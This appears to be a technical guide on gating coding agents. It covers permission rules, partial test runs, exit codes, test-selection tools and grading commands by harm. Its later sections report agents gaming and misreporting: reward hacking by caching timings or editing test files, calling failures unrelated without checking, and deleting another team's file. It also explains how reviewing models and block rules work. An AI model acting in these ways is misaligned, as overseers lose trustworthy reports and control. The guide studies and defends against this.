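Codex gives the agent the reason for a refusal and tells it to stop and ask the user if no safer route exists. It ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but Auto-review's model reviews the request again and can still refuse it.

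### Work that a person should still review

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March it wrote that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. Its later study does not contradict this, because most of the testers were evidently not checking carefully.

The developer also knows things that the reviewing model doesn't. Someone who works on the shop knows that `shop_test` is not really a test database, or that a colleague still needs an old branch, even if nobody has written it down. This knowledge helps only if the developer reads the prompt, and the evidence on fatigue suggests keeping prompts rare. Making prompts rare is not enough, because the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Each prompt should also be about something the developer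 understands and show what the command will change.

For the shop, a reasonable arrangement is to run ordinary work in auto mode and add ask rules for the few commands that affect customers:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)", "Bash(npm run migrate *)"]
  }
}
```

Here `npm run migrate` stands for the script that changes the structure of the production database. Another script that starts the same migration would not match the rule, so it would go to the reviewing model. This is one more reason not to give the agent the production password.

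## What a passing test run shows when only some tests ran

For the gate on code changes, "the tests passed" means little until someone knows which tests ran.

A test slice is a part of a test suite that runs in place of the whole. If the shop's server code were in Python, its developers would probably use pytest, a popular test runner, and each of these commands could produce a slice:

| Command | Tests that do not run |
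|---|---|
| `pytest tests/search/test_ranking.py` | Everything outside one file |
| `pytest -k search` | Tests whose names do not match `search` |
| `pytest -m "not slow"` | Tests that the developers have marked as slow |
| `pytest`, without a network connection | Integration tests that skip themselves when they cannot connect |

Integration tests check that parts of a system, such as the payments module and a database, work together. The last row is the easiest to miss because the command selects the whole suite. pytest's *How to use skip and xfail* gives an unavailable database as a common reason for skipping a test.

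### How a command gate can cause a slice

Suppose the team wrote the allow rule `Bash(pytest tests/search)` while the agent was working on search, and has no other rule for tests. The agent now edits the payments module. It can run the search tests immediately, but plain `pytest` matches no rule, so in manual mode the agent has to wait for the developer, and in `dontAsk` mode the harness blocks the command. The easiest option is to run the search tests and report, truthfully, that they passed.

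The sandbox can have the same effect. With the network off, the payments tests cannot reach the card processor's test server. If the developers wrote those tests to skip when the server is unavailable, the run passes without them. If a time limit cuts off the full run, the agent may also settle for a shorter one.

As with `npm test`, the agent can run almost any code by editing the tests, so the narrow rule adds little safety. The team could reasonably allow the full suite as well, as long as the sandbox is on.

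That rule should be the exact command `Bash(pytest)`, not `Bash(pytest *)`, because some pytest options are dangerous. `--basetemp` sets the folder for temporary files, and pytest deletes that folder if it already exists, according to a warning in its source code. pytest rejects the current folder and its parents, but `pytest --basetemp=payments` could delete the payments module.

### What exit codes leave out

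When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, and 0 means success. In `pytest && git push`, the shell runs `git push` only if pytest returns 0. Many automated gates check only the exit code.

pytest's *Exit codes* lists seven codes, and none of them is for skipped tests:

| What happened | Exit code |
|---|---|
| Every selected test passed | 0 |
| Some tests passed and pytest skipped the others | 0 |
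| pytest skipped every selected test | 0 |
| `pytest --collect-only` listed the tests without running them | 0 |
| At least one test failed | 1 |
| The user interrupted the run | 2 |
| The filter matched no tests | 5 |

The second and third rows follow from pytest's source code. After a normal run, pytest returns 1 if any test failed, 5 if no tests were left after filtering, and 0 otherwise. Pytest still collects skipped tests and doesn't count them as failures, so a run can return 0, which means success, even if every test was skipped. However, if the developers skip a whole file as it loads, pytest never collects the tests inside it, and a run with no other tests returns 5.

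`unittest`, Python's built-in test framework, behaves much the same way. According to its documentation, it exits with code 5 only when it has neither run nor skipped any tests.

A filter that matches no tests is less of a problem, because most automated systems treat any exit code other than 0 as a failure. Code Maven's *No test selected* shows a run in which the filter `-k long` deselected all five tests and pytest exited with code 5. The output lists no failed tests, which could confuse an agent or person who reads only the text.

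How the agent writes the command can also hide a failure. Agents often shorten long output with a command such as `pytest | tail -n 5`, which keeps only the last five lines. By default, the shell then reports the exit code of `tail`, which is 0 even if tests failed.

The flag `-rs` makes pytest print the reason for each skip. Katins's plugin, *pytest-error-for-skips*, is stricter and turns every skipped test into a failure. It suits a machine that has the database and network connection the tests need, but in the agent's sandbox it would make the full suite fail every time.

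### How much evidence a slice loses

Suppose that 10% of the agent's changes contain a regression. The full suite catches 80% of regressions and a slice catches 30%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how the calculation works. For 1,000 changes:

| | Full suite | Slice |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a regression | 100 | 100 |
| Regressions caught | 80 | 30 |
| Regressions that pass | 20 | 70 |
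| Harmless changes that pass | 900 | 900 |
| All changes that pass | 920 | 970 |
| **Chance of a regression after a pass** | **20 / 920 = 2.2%** | **70 / 970 = 7.2%** |

The last row is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence. If `r` is the share of changes with a regression and `d` is the share of regressions that the tests catch, then:

`chance of a regression after a pass = r × (1 − d) / (r × (1 − d) + (1 − r))`

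Without any tests, the chance of a regression would be 10%. A pass on the full suite removes most of that risk, while a pass on the slice removes just over a quarter. The full pass divides the odds of a regression by five, and the slice pass divides them by only about 1.4.

Running a smaller slice of the tests weakens the evidence from a pass, but not from a failure. If a test in the slice fails because of the change, the team has found a regression, whatever the other tests would show.

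The calculation assumes that harmless changes always pass, but real suites often contain flaky tests, which sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the change. If random failures were equally likely for good and bad changes, the 2.2% and 7.2% would stay the same, because both kinds of change would lose the same share of passes. But a failure would be weaker evidence of a regression. With a 5% chance of a random failure in each full run, the suite would stop 81 changes that contain a regression and 45 that don't.

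The calculation also assumes that the change had a 10% chance of causing a regression before any tests ran. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) found that 26 of 86 patches, or proposed sets of code changes, from a small model broke at least one test that had passed before. If the starting chance were 30%, the chance of a regression would be 7.9% after the full suite passed and 23.1% after the slice passed. The model in that study ran on consumer hardware, and a stronger agent would probably have a lower starting chance.

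The assumption that matters most is the 30%, since a slice does not catch the same share of regressions in every change. The search tests may be nearly as good as the full suite for a change to the search ranking and nearly useless for a change to payments:

| Tests that ran | Share of regressions caught | Chance of a regression after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Full suite | 80% | 2.2% |
| Slice that covers the edited code well | 75% | 2.7% |
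| Slice in the first example | 30% | 7.2% |
| Slice for an unrelated module | 5% | 9.5% |
| None | 0% | 10.0% |

The number of tests in a partial run is a poor guide to how much a pass shows, because fifty tests that exercise the edited code can be better evidence that the edit works than a thousand tests that never run it.

### A measured loss

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, has been used to measure how much a partial test run misses. It checks an agent's patch by running only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took three agents' patches that had passed those tests and ran all the developers' tests on them.

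| Agent | Patches that passed the slice | Of these, failed the full set |
|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) |

The researchers reran the failing tests 20 times on the developers' own fix to exclude flaky ones, and they ignored failures that concerned only coding style. The equivalent figure in the example above is 5.2%, because 50 of the 970 changes that pass the slice would fail the full suite. These agents date from early 2025 or before, so the rates for current agents could well be lower. On the other hand, the slice was better targeted than most because it came from developers who already knew the correct fix.

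One of the failed patches was meant to make Django, a framework for building websites, save session data in an older format. The patch passed the tests in the slice, but a test in another file showed that the existing code for reading the older format could not read the data it saved. The shop would have the same problem if the agent changed how the payments module saves an order and tested only the saving.

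A full test run also misses regressions. Wang and colleagues used a language model to write extra tests that compared the agents' patches with the developers' fixes. They inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the fixes and judged 22 to be definitely wrong. For most of the other 55, the issue was too vague to determine the correct behaviour. Running all the developers' tests had caught only 11 of the 22 wrong patches. This small sample suggests that an estimated catch rate of 80% may be too high.

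### Safe test selection

A partial test run loses no evidence if the change could not have affected the skipped tests. Safe test selection tools aim for this by working out which code each test depends on, comparing that with the code that changed, and running every test that the change could affect.

Suppose the agent edits `format_price`, a function that rounds prices for the search page. The payments module also uses this function to print receipts. A developer who thinks of this as a search change would run only the search tests, but a tool that follows dependencies would also select the receipt tests.

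If the selection is safe, the tests it leaves out will give the same results as before. A pass on the selected tests is then as strong evidence as a pass on the full suite, and the figure in the example is 2.2% for both. This holds only if the omitted tests passed on the previous version, so someone must have run the full suite at some point.

Dependencies are hard to find in Python code. Which `total` function `order.total()` calls may depend on what `order` is when the program runs, so a tool that only reads the code may be unable to identify the function. In an evaluation by Bouzenia and colleagues, one such tool failed on 11 of 50 real projects. On the other 39, it found 49% of the calls that a second tool recorded while the programs ran.

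A simpler method tracks whole files and runs every test that imports a changed file, directly or through other files. This is safe but saves very little time in Python, because importing a module also loads the `__init__.py` files of the packages that contain it, and those often import many more files. In ten Python projects, the average test file ended up importing 83% of the source files.

### NameRTS and BabelRTS

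NameRTS avoids having to work out exactly which function a call refers to. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026), in *Names Are All You Need*, designed it to match names instead:

1. It lists the functions, classes and shared variables in the project, along with the names that each one uses.
2. For each test file, it starts with the names in the test and finds all the code those names could refer to. It then adds the names used in that code, and continues until it finds nothing new.
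3. If the code it has reached includes anything that changed, it selects the test file.

If the shop has a `total` function for carts and another for invoices, NameRTS normally treats a test that uses the name as if it could call either. It therefore runs some unnecessary tests but is less likely to miss a needed one. Very common names would link a test to most of the project, so for the 500 names that spread furthest, NameRTS follows a function only if it recorded the test calling that function in an earlier run.

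Wang and colleagues tested NameRTS on 500 commits, 50 from each of ten open-source projects. To find out which test files each commit affected, they added code to the changed functions to record which tests called them. They compared NameRTS with BabelRTS, an earlier tool that tracks dependencies between files, and with EkstaP, a more cautious file-based tool they built for the comparison.

| Tool | Test files skipped | Testing time saved | Commits with every affected test kept |
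|---|---|---|---|
| NameRTS | 69.9% | 45.6% | 99.6% |
| BabelRTS | 28.4% | 22.0% | 76.6% |
| EkstaP | 7.4% | 3.1% | 100% |

A perfect tool would have skipped 80.7% of the test files, so NameRTS came fairly close. Its overhead is about 10% of the full suite's running time, which is already subtracted from the time saved.

BabelRTS's results varied widely between projects. On the plotting library matplotlib, it skipped 97.6% of the test files but kept every affected test for only 14% of commits, because it looked for the source code in the wrong folder. Without matplotlib, its average would be about 84%. It also did badly on pylint, which loads many of its parts as plugins while running, so a tool that only reads the code can't detect the connection.

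NameRTS missed tests in two of the 500 commits. In pylint, data left over from one test stopped a later test from calling a function it would normally call, so NameRTS had no record of the call. In the documentation tool Sphinx, an outside library called a function in the project, and NameRTS does not analyse outside libraries. The second case matters for the shop because payment libraries often work this way. The shop gives the library a function, and the library calls it when a payment succeeds or fails.

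The test also left out commits that changed no Python source files. A new tax rate in a settings file or a new version of the payment library can break the shop without changing any of its Python code. The 99.6% figure doesn't cover changes like these, and a full run is the simplest way to test them.

### Predictive test selection

Some large companies have used machine learning to choose which tests to run. The symposium volume *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) named papers from Facebook and Google as the only public examples its contributor knew of. Facebook's method, predictive test selection, estimates how likely each test is to fail and runs those most likely to fail. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) describes a model of this kind that used past test results, how often files changed, how many people had edited them, and how closely the changed files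 were connected to each test.

This is useful for a company with more tests than it can run on every change, but it is not safe selection, because the model can leave out an affected test that it predicts will pass. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) points out that how often a test has failed cannot identify tests that newly fail. If the shop has a test for double charges that has never failed, that record would count against running it even when a change causes double charges.

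### Why teams use slices anyway

Győri and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, examined 13,961 sets of changes and found that only about 7.8 to 17.4% of tests were relevant to a typical set.

Running the rest takes time, especially for an agent that tests after every edit. The full suite for SymPy, a mathematics library, took 23 minutes in the NameRTS study. An agent that ran it ten times during a task would spend almost four hours waiting. A one-minute subset of the tests lets the agent find and fix most of its mistakes while it works, and the team can save the full run for changes that could do enough harm to justify the wait.

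The time saved can also lead to more testing. In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to make Python libraries faster without breaking them. After each attempt, their system ran the tests affected by the change and returned any failures to the agent. It selected those tests with pytest-testmon, a plugin that records which code each test runs. The system ran 66 to 99% fewer tests than the full suite on one benchmark and 47 to 98% fewer on the other.

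The researchers compared this with an otherwise identical system that returned only timings. The selected tests raised the share of correct patches from 91.2% to 96.1% on the first benchmark and from 80% to 93% on the second. The first gain is only five tasks out of 102, and each result comes from a single run, but the share rose on both benchmarks.

### Who chose the slice

In that experiment, a tool chose the tests from a record of what code each one had run. An agent chooses by judgement, and Deng and colleagues observed that agents tend to test their changes narrowly. The agent's selection is weaker evidence, even if it contains the same number of tests and produces the same line of output, because the agent is likely to overlook the same connection when it picks the tests as it did when it wrote the code. If it did not realise that receipts use `format_price`, it has no reason to run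 the tests for receipts.

Alonso and colleagues built TDAD, a tool that writes a text file listing the tests related to each source file. The agent searches this list before it submits a patch and chooses which tests to run. With the list, the share of previously passing tests that the patches broke fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. When the agent was told to write tests first but had no list, the share rose to 9.94%.

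The idea is sensible, but this experiment supports it only weakly, despite these percentages. With the list, the patches broke 407 fewer tests in total, but two tasks account for 390 of those, and in one of the two the agent produced no patch. The number of patches that broke at least one test hardly changed, from 26 of 86 without the list to 25 of 74 with it.

A tool's selection of tests also needs checking. pytest-testmon follows only Python code, so it can miss tests that depend on code in another language, such as C. On two tasks in llama-cpp, a project built around C++ code, it selected none of the six available tests. A gate that counted an empty selection as a pass would have done so without any test evidence.

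### What to record about a test run

A gate on code changes can take all this into account only if it has the details of the run. The harness is in the best position to record them, since it already has the command and the output and does not need to rely on the agent's summary. For a run of the shop's search tests, the record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact command | `pytest tests/search -rs` |
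| Code version | Commit `4f2a9c1`, with no uncommitted changes |
| Tests selected | 90 of 1,200, chosen by the agent |
| Tests run | 84 |
| Tests skipped | 6, because no database was available |
| Result | 84 passed, none failed; exit code 0 |

Most of this is easy to collect. `pytest --collect-only` gives the total number of tests, and `-rs` gives the reasons for skips. In `unittest`, the result object holds the number of tests run, the failures, and each skipped test with its reason. The harness has to add who or what chose the tests, because the test runner doesn't have that information. If a selection tool chose them, the record should also include the last version that passed the full suite.

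With these details, the gate can use simple rules to reject a run in which no test ran, or one that skipped a test the team considers essential. If the change is to the payments module but all 90 tests came from `tests/search`, the gate can request the payments tests as well.

The code version matters because agents often make one more edit after the tests pass. If the recorded commit differs from the one the team is about to accept, the gate should request a new run.

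## How far an agent's own test runs can be trusted

A complete record of a test run still leaves open whether the tests were any good, and coding agents often write the tests themselves.

Suppose the shop's developers ask an agent to add refunds to the payments module. The specification says that a refund returns the amount the customer paid. Every test the agent runs passes, but the shop could still have a problem for any of these reasons:

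| Weakness | Example | Would running the whole suite help? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran too few of the existing tests | The change breaks receipts, and the agent skipped the receipt tests | Yes |
| No test covers the behaviour | Nobody has written a test for a customer who clicks "refund" twice | No |
| The agent's test repeats the agent's misunderstanding | The agent refunds the full price of a discounted order, and its test expects the full price | No |

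### Self-tests and hidden tests in FeatureArc

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a pass on an agent's own tests reveals about its code. They gave ten coding agents 73 features to build, drawn from the histories of 53 open-source repositories. Each feature had 2 to 10 stages, and each stage extended the code the agent had already written.

The agents could run whatever tests they liked. After each stage, the researchers ran hidden tests of the new behaviour and of behaviour that already worked. They never told the agent the results, so an agent that failed a stage started the next one with faulty code.

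This table gives the share of stages that passed the hidden tests for new behaviour:

| | All stages | Stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| After a stage that passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| After a stage that failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

In every row, a pass on the agent's own tests adds only one or two percentage points. It divides the odds of failure by about 1.1, less than the 1.4 for the weak slice in the earlier Bayes calculation.

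Hard tasks might have distorted this comparison, so Wang and colleagues also compared agents working on the same stage of the same feature. Agents succeeded in 52.9% of cases when their own tests passed and in 47.9% when those tests failed, so an agent's own test results are only weak evidence of success. Gemini 3.8 Flash ended 97.3% of its stages with its own tests passing, but about half of those stages failed the hidden tests.

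In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. It had checked this by running the same test on the earlier code in only 23 of those cases. Many of the explanations may have been right, since 45.2% of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests.

### Why an agent's tests agree with its mistakes

More thorough tests helped somewhat. When the agent's tests exercised every requirement in the specification, 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% when the agent's tests exercised only some. Even with every requirement exercised, about 45% of stages failed the hidden tests.

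A researcher examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In all 60, the agent could have known what the hidden tests required. The specification stated the expected behaviour outright in 34 stages, and it followed from the specifications in 12 and from the existing code in 14. The agents had misread this information, overlooked a case or made an error in the logic.

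Some of the failures came from mismatched names. In 228 stages, the hidden tests could not compile because of something the agent had done, most often a missing function or a parameter of the wrong type. Suppose the shop's specification calls for a function named `refund_order` and the agent writes `refundOrder`. The agent's tests call `refundOrder` and pass, but any other program that follows the specification will fail when it calls `refund_order`.

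In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent did not notice the earlier fault. It noticed the fault in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so detecting faults seems to be harder than repairing them.

Agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 83.6% of first stages and completing 49.3% of whole features. Testing only the latest extension would have hidden part of the gap between stages passed and features completed, because 69 of the 273 runs that passed the hidden tests for the last stage failed when the researchers tested the whole feature.

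The agents were much better at preserving existing behaviour. In the 215 runs where the new feature worked, their edits broke older behaviour in only about seven (3.3%). If the shop's new refunds work, the agent probably hasn't broken the search page.

But the team does not know in advance which features work. Of all features, including those with faulty new behaviour, 11.1% failed the tests for existing behaviour. Those tests also cover only what the repositories' developers thought to test.

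The experiment withheld all feedback between stages. A developer who tried out refunds before asking for the next extension would probably catch many of these faults early.

### Tests that never check the effect

In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, recreate ten Linux programs from their manuals. One of them was `less`, which displays text one screen at a time. The new version passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests, but eleven of its options had no effect because the program accepted and stored them, then ignored them.

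Some of the tests checked only that the program accepted an option. A similar test for the shop might check only that a partial refund finishes without an error message, so it would pass even if no money reached the customer.

The new version of `make` passed all its agent-written tests and went through more than 20 rounds of agent review, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers found the gaps by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other pieces of software, including the PostgreSQL database. Filling them took about another week.

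This happened even though the researchers had separated the work. An agent turned the manual into a checklist and a set of tests before anyone wrote code, and agents with a fresh context reviewed the result. Having a second agent write the tests is therefore not enough if those tests are shallow. Human-written tests have gaps too. Four reviews, the agent's tests and the original project's test suite all failed to catch a missing option in `grep`, a text-search program.

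When Shafique and colleagues fed the agents' finished programs random input to provoke crashes and hangs, the programs were typically as reliable as the human-written versions, and often more so. The agents also generally detected regressions when an existing test exercised the affected behaviour, which fits the low regression rate in FeatureArc.

Sometimes an agent cannot test its code against the software or service it must work with. *GameSWE* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write or repair add-ons for 12 video games without access to the games. In at least 31.0% of the 617 failed attempts, the agent reported that its own checks had passed. The shop's agent has the same problem if its sandbox blocks the card processor's test server, because it can then test refunds only against a stand-in, which may behave differently from the real service.

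### Tests chosen from coverage data

A tool can at least correct an agent's narrow choice of existing tests. PerfAgent, the system by Deng and colleagues from the previous section, used coverage data to select the tests that a change could affect. It ran an average of 109 out of about 34,000 tests on tasks from the numerical library NumPy, and about 4,700 out of 130,000 on tasks from the data library pandas in the same benchmark.

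Correctness rose on both benchmarks, but the full results give the tests less of the credit on one of them. The researchers also tried giving the agent a profile, a summary of where the program spends its time:

| Feedback after each attempt | Correct patches, GSO | Correct patches, SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Timings only | 91.2% | 80% |
| Timings and selected tests | 96.1% | 93% |
| Timings and profile | 95.1% | 83% |
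| All three | 96.1% | 90% |

On GSO, the profile raised correctness almost as much as the tests did, although it contains no information about correctness, so the gain there may be partly chance. SWE-fficiency-Lite provides better evidence that the selected tests help, because the profile alone made little difference there.

The researchers first ran each test suite five times in random order and removed every test that failed in any run. This keeps the agent from trying to fix unrelated failures, but a team that does the same loses any protection the removed tests gave.

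### Pressure to test less

Each test run takes time and money. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) found that agents reran identical tests on unchanged code in 50 to 83% of tasks, depending on the agent. These reruns accounted for up to 5.4% of a task's cost.

The researchers tried to reduce such waste by adding advice to the agents' instructions. One set of advice, which they wrote themselves, told agents to save the test output and search it instead of rerunning the tests, and to submit their best solution unverified if they got stuck on verification. This set cut costs by 8 to 42% in six of eight settings.

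Language models wrote the other sets from records of earlier runs. Under the set for MiniMax-M3, the agent was to test the modules that exercise the changed code "plus a small set of clearly related ones" and leave broader testing to the project's continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically tests each proposed change.

Neither approach did much measurable harm. The only drop in success rate larger than normal variation between runs was 1.5 percentage points. But SWE-bench Verified, one of the two benchmarks, runs only some of each project's tests, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of success may miss regressions.

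The shop can safely adopt the advice about saved output, because rerunning the same test on the same code rarely adds evidence. The advice to test fewer modules is reasonable only if CI runs the rest before the team accepts the change.

### More tests than the task needs

Agents also test too much. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, gave four models 48 tasks in two versions. One version stated how much testing to do, such as running one named test once, and the other left that to the agent. They counted a run as excessive if, for example, the agent repeated a test that had passed or ran tests outside the scope of the request.

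| Model | Excessive runs, amount stated | Excessive runs, amount not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.6% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.7% | 78.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.4% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.4% | 97.9% |

Excessive runs succeeded about as often as the others but typically took 46% longer. One clear instruction removed most of the excess, and none of the four models skipped a test that the instruction required.

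Much of the excess testing came from running the full suite, which agents did in about half of the runs where no amount of testing was specified. Running the full suite is wasteful after a small documentation edit but can be worthwhile after a change to payments. Luo and colleagues left out cases where the right amount of testing depends on how much harm a failure would do, so their rates are not evidence that agents test important changes too much.

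In the same study, a small model trained to correct the habit using only examples of excess learned to do less of everything. It skipped the required test in up to 11.9% of runs, and its completion rate on tasks like those in its training fell from 99.0% to 69.8%. Adding examples of skipped tests to the training fixed both problems.

### Agents that satisfy the check without doing the task

An agent can pass a check without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

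*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

Gray Swan's definition includes faking test results, tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The model may therefore fake its tests less often than the 62.8% rate, but that rate is still a strong reason to keep the model away from the checks on its own work.

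Deng and colleagues observed cheating aimed at a measurement. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, their hack detector flagged 18 patches from an agent that received only timings. Most stored the result of the first run and returned it when the benchmark repeated the calculation. The number fell to three after the researchers changed the script to time only the first run. Another of the 18 altered test files that the benchmark used to check correctness.

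Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor safeguard. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes they may have misunderstood what was allowed.

### Tests that reject correct work

A test can also fail because the test itself is wrong. OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified and reported in February 2026 that many of the tests it examined rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The FeatureArc researchers excluded six of their 100 candidate tasks because the tests were defective or required behaviour that the specification never mentioned.

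Ordinary projects have this problem whenever a change is meant to replace old behaviour. In one task that Hu and colleagues studied, an agent working on Django wrote a patch that failed one test, which expected the behaviour the task was meant to remove. The agent recognised this but could not decide whether it was allowed to edit the test. It ran one test suite 22 times and a single test 18 times without changing the patch again, until it reached its step limit and failed the task.

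A rule that forbids agents from editing any test would have the same effect in the shop. If the team changes its refund policy, some of the old refund tests should fail, and someone has to update them. The agent can propose the new version, but a person should approve it, because an edit that corrects an outdated test can look just like one that hides a fault.

### Checks that the agent should not run alone

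The agent should keep running quick tests while it works, but the gate on code changes needs evidence from elsewhere:

| Check | Who or what should run it | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The existing suite, or a safe selection from it, on the final version of the code | The harness or CI | The agent chooses too few tests or edits the code afterwards |
| A failing test, repeated on the code from before the change | The harness | The agent calls a failure old without checking |
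| A comparison of the test files before and after the change | The harness, with a person approving edits to existing tests | The agent weakens a test to make it pass |
| Tests of the new behaviour | CI, using tests by a person or model that has read the specification but not the agent's code | The agent's tests repeat its misunderstanding |
| A refund through the card processor's test server | CI, with the network access it needs | The sandbox hides how the real service behaves |

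The first three are easy to automate because they need no judgement about what the code should do. The harness should take the test command and its settings from the version the team last accepted, so the agent cannot change what the check runs.

Tests of new behaviour take more effort to write, and FeatureArc suggests that most faults are in new behaviour. If the team has no time to write these tests, a developer can at least read the expected values in the agent's tests. For an order that cost £50 before a £10 discount, the test should expect a refund of £40. The developer can then disable the line that sends the refund and run the tests again. If the tests still pass, they don't check whether the refund is sent.

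## Grading a command by the harm it could do

Careful checks take time, so a team has to decide which commands need them. One way is to assign each command a consequence tier, which grades how much harm it could do in the situation where the agent proposes it. Command families are a good start but aren't enough, because `git push` stays in the same family whether it sends a spelling correction to the team's private repository or a list of customers to a public one.

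### Four questions that set the tier

1. How bad is the worst likely result? Losing a scratch file is a nuisance, but losing the orders table could close the shop.
2. Can anyone undo it? Git can restore a committed file, but nobody can recall a customer list once strangers have copied it.
3. How many people or systems does it reach? Anthropic describes an agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of containers on a cluster. Auto mode stopped it.
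4. Did the user ask for it? In another of Anthropic's cases, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account.

Severity, reversibility and reach place the command in a tier. No standard set of tiers exists, but the shop could use these:

| Tier | What could happen | Example | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Harm stays in the developer's workspace and is easy to undo | Deleting old build output | Run it in the sandbox |
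| Medium | The developer loses some work, or a colleague has to repair something | Deleting a local branch with unmerged work | Reviewing model |
| High | Customers notice, or the damage is hard to undo | Changing the structure of the production database | Developer |
| Critical | The shop may not recover | Deleting the production database and its backups | Deny |

An action that goes beyond what the user asked for moves up one tier. For example, the agent could delete an unmerged branch the developer had named if the reviewing model agreed, but it would have to ask before deleting one that merely looked old. Low-tier actions can stay in that tier, because something like an unrequested scratch file isn't worth anyone's attention.

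### One command, several tiers

The text of a command often leaves the tier open:

| Command | Lower tier | Higher tier | What the gate needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git push` | The team's private repository | A public repository | Who can read the destination |
| `git reset --hard` | No uncommitted changes | A day of uncommitted work | The output of `git status` |
| `git commit --amend` | A commit the agent made this session and has not pushed | A colleague's commit, or one already pushed | Who made the commit and where it has gone |
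| `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` | `$DIR` is the build folder | `$DIR` is empty, so the deletion starts at the root of the disk | The value of `$DIR` |

For pushes, auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. According to Anthropic, the reviewing model treats a repository as private unless there is evidence that it is public, such as its name or a message from the user. If the shop publishes its search module as open source, the team should therefore list that repository as public in auto mode's settings. The model still flags pushes of passwords or customers' personal data to private destinations.

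For a hard reset, the reviewing model assumes that the command would discard work unless the `git status` output shows otherwise.

### Anthropic's harm scale

Anthropic has used a scale from 0 to 10 that combines severity, reversibility and reach:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Harm to a production system | Deleting rows from a production database |
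| 10 | Irreversible harm to the whole company | Leaking all of its source code |

A second scale, also from 0 to 10, measures how explicitly the user asked for the action. The two scales need to be separate because users sometimes do want to delete production rows.

Anthropic applied both scales to Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. The sample contained only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded the sessions. Harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The manually approved sessions also had a higher rate of such harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

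These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary sessions, since the sample included only sessions flagged as suspicious. The selection could also distort the comparison if the pipeline flags auto mode sessions for milder reasons, because serious harm would then make up a smaller share of them even if auto mode prevented nothing. Developers may also have chosen manual mode for riskier work, as Anthropic advises for changes to production. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions or a human check of the model's grades. The result is in the same direction as the tester study's, but it is weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference.

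### Block rules based on consequences

Auto mode's default rules already depend largely on consequences. In March 2026 there were more than twenty, which Anthropic sorted into four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Overwriting history with a force push, mass deletion of cloud storage |
| Weakening security | Turning off logging, installing a key for later access, changing the agent's own permissions |
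| Trusting something without good reason | Running code from an outside repository, searching for usable passwords |
| Skipping review or affecting other people | Deploying to production, changing jobs the agent did not create |

Each group includes commands from several families. By September the list also covered comments that trigger automated systems. For example, in a team that uses Atlantis, an infrastructure tool, posting the comment `atlantis apply` under a pull request changes live systems. Whether a deletion is allowed also depends on who owns the jobs. Anthropic lets the agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, but auto mode blocks a deletion with `--all` that would also delete other people's jobs.

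Most of these rules are soft denials, which a sufficiently specific request can override. The reviewing model applies hard denials first, then soft denials, then exceptions to the soft denials, and finally the user's explicit request. The built-in hard denial covers sending data such as source code or passwords to outside parties. No request can override it, so a developer who wants to send such data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

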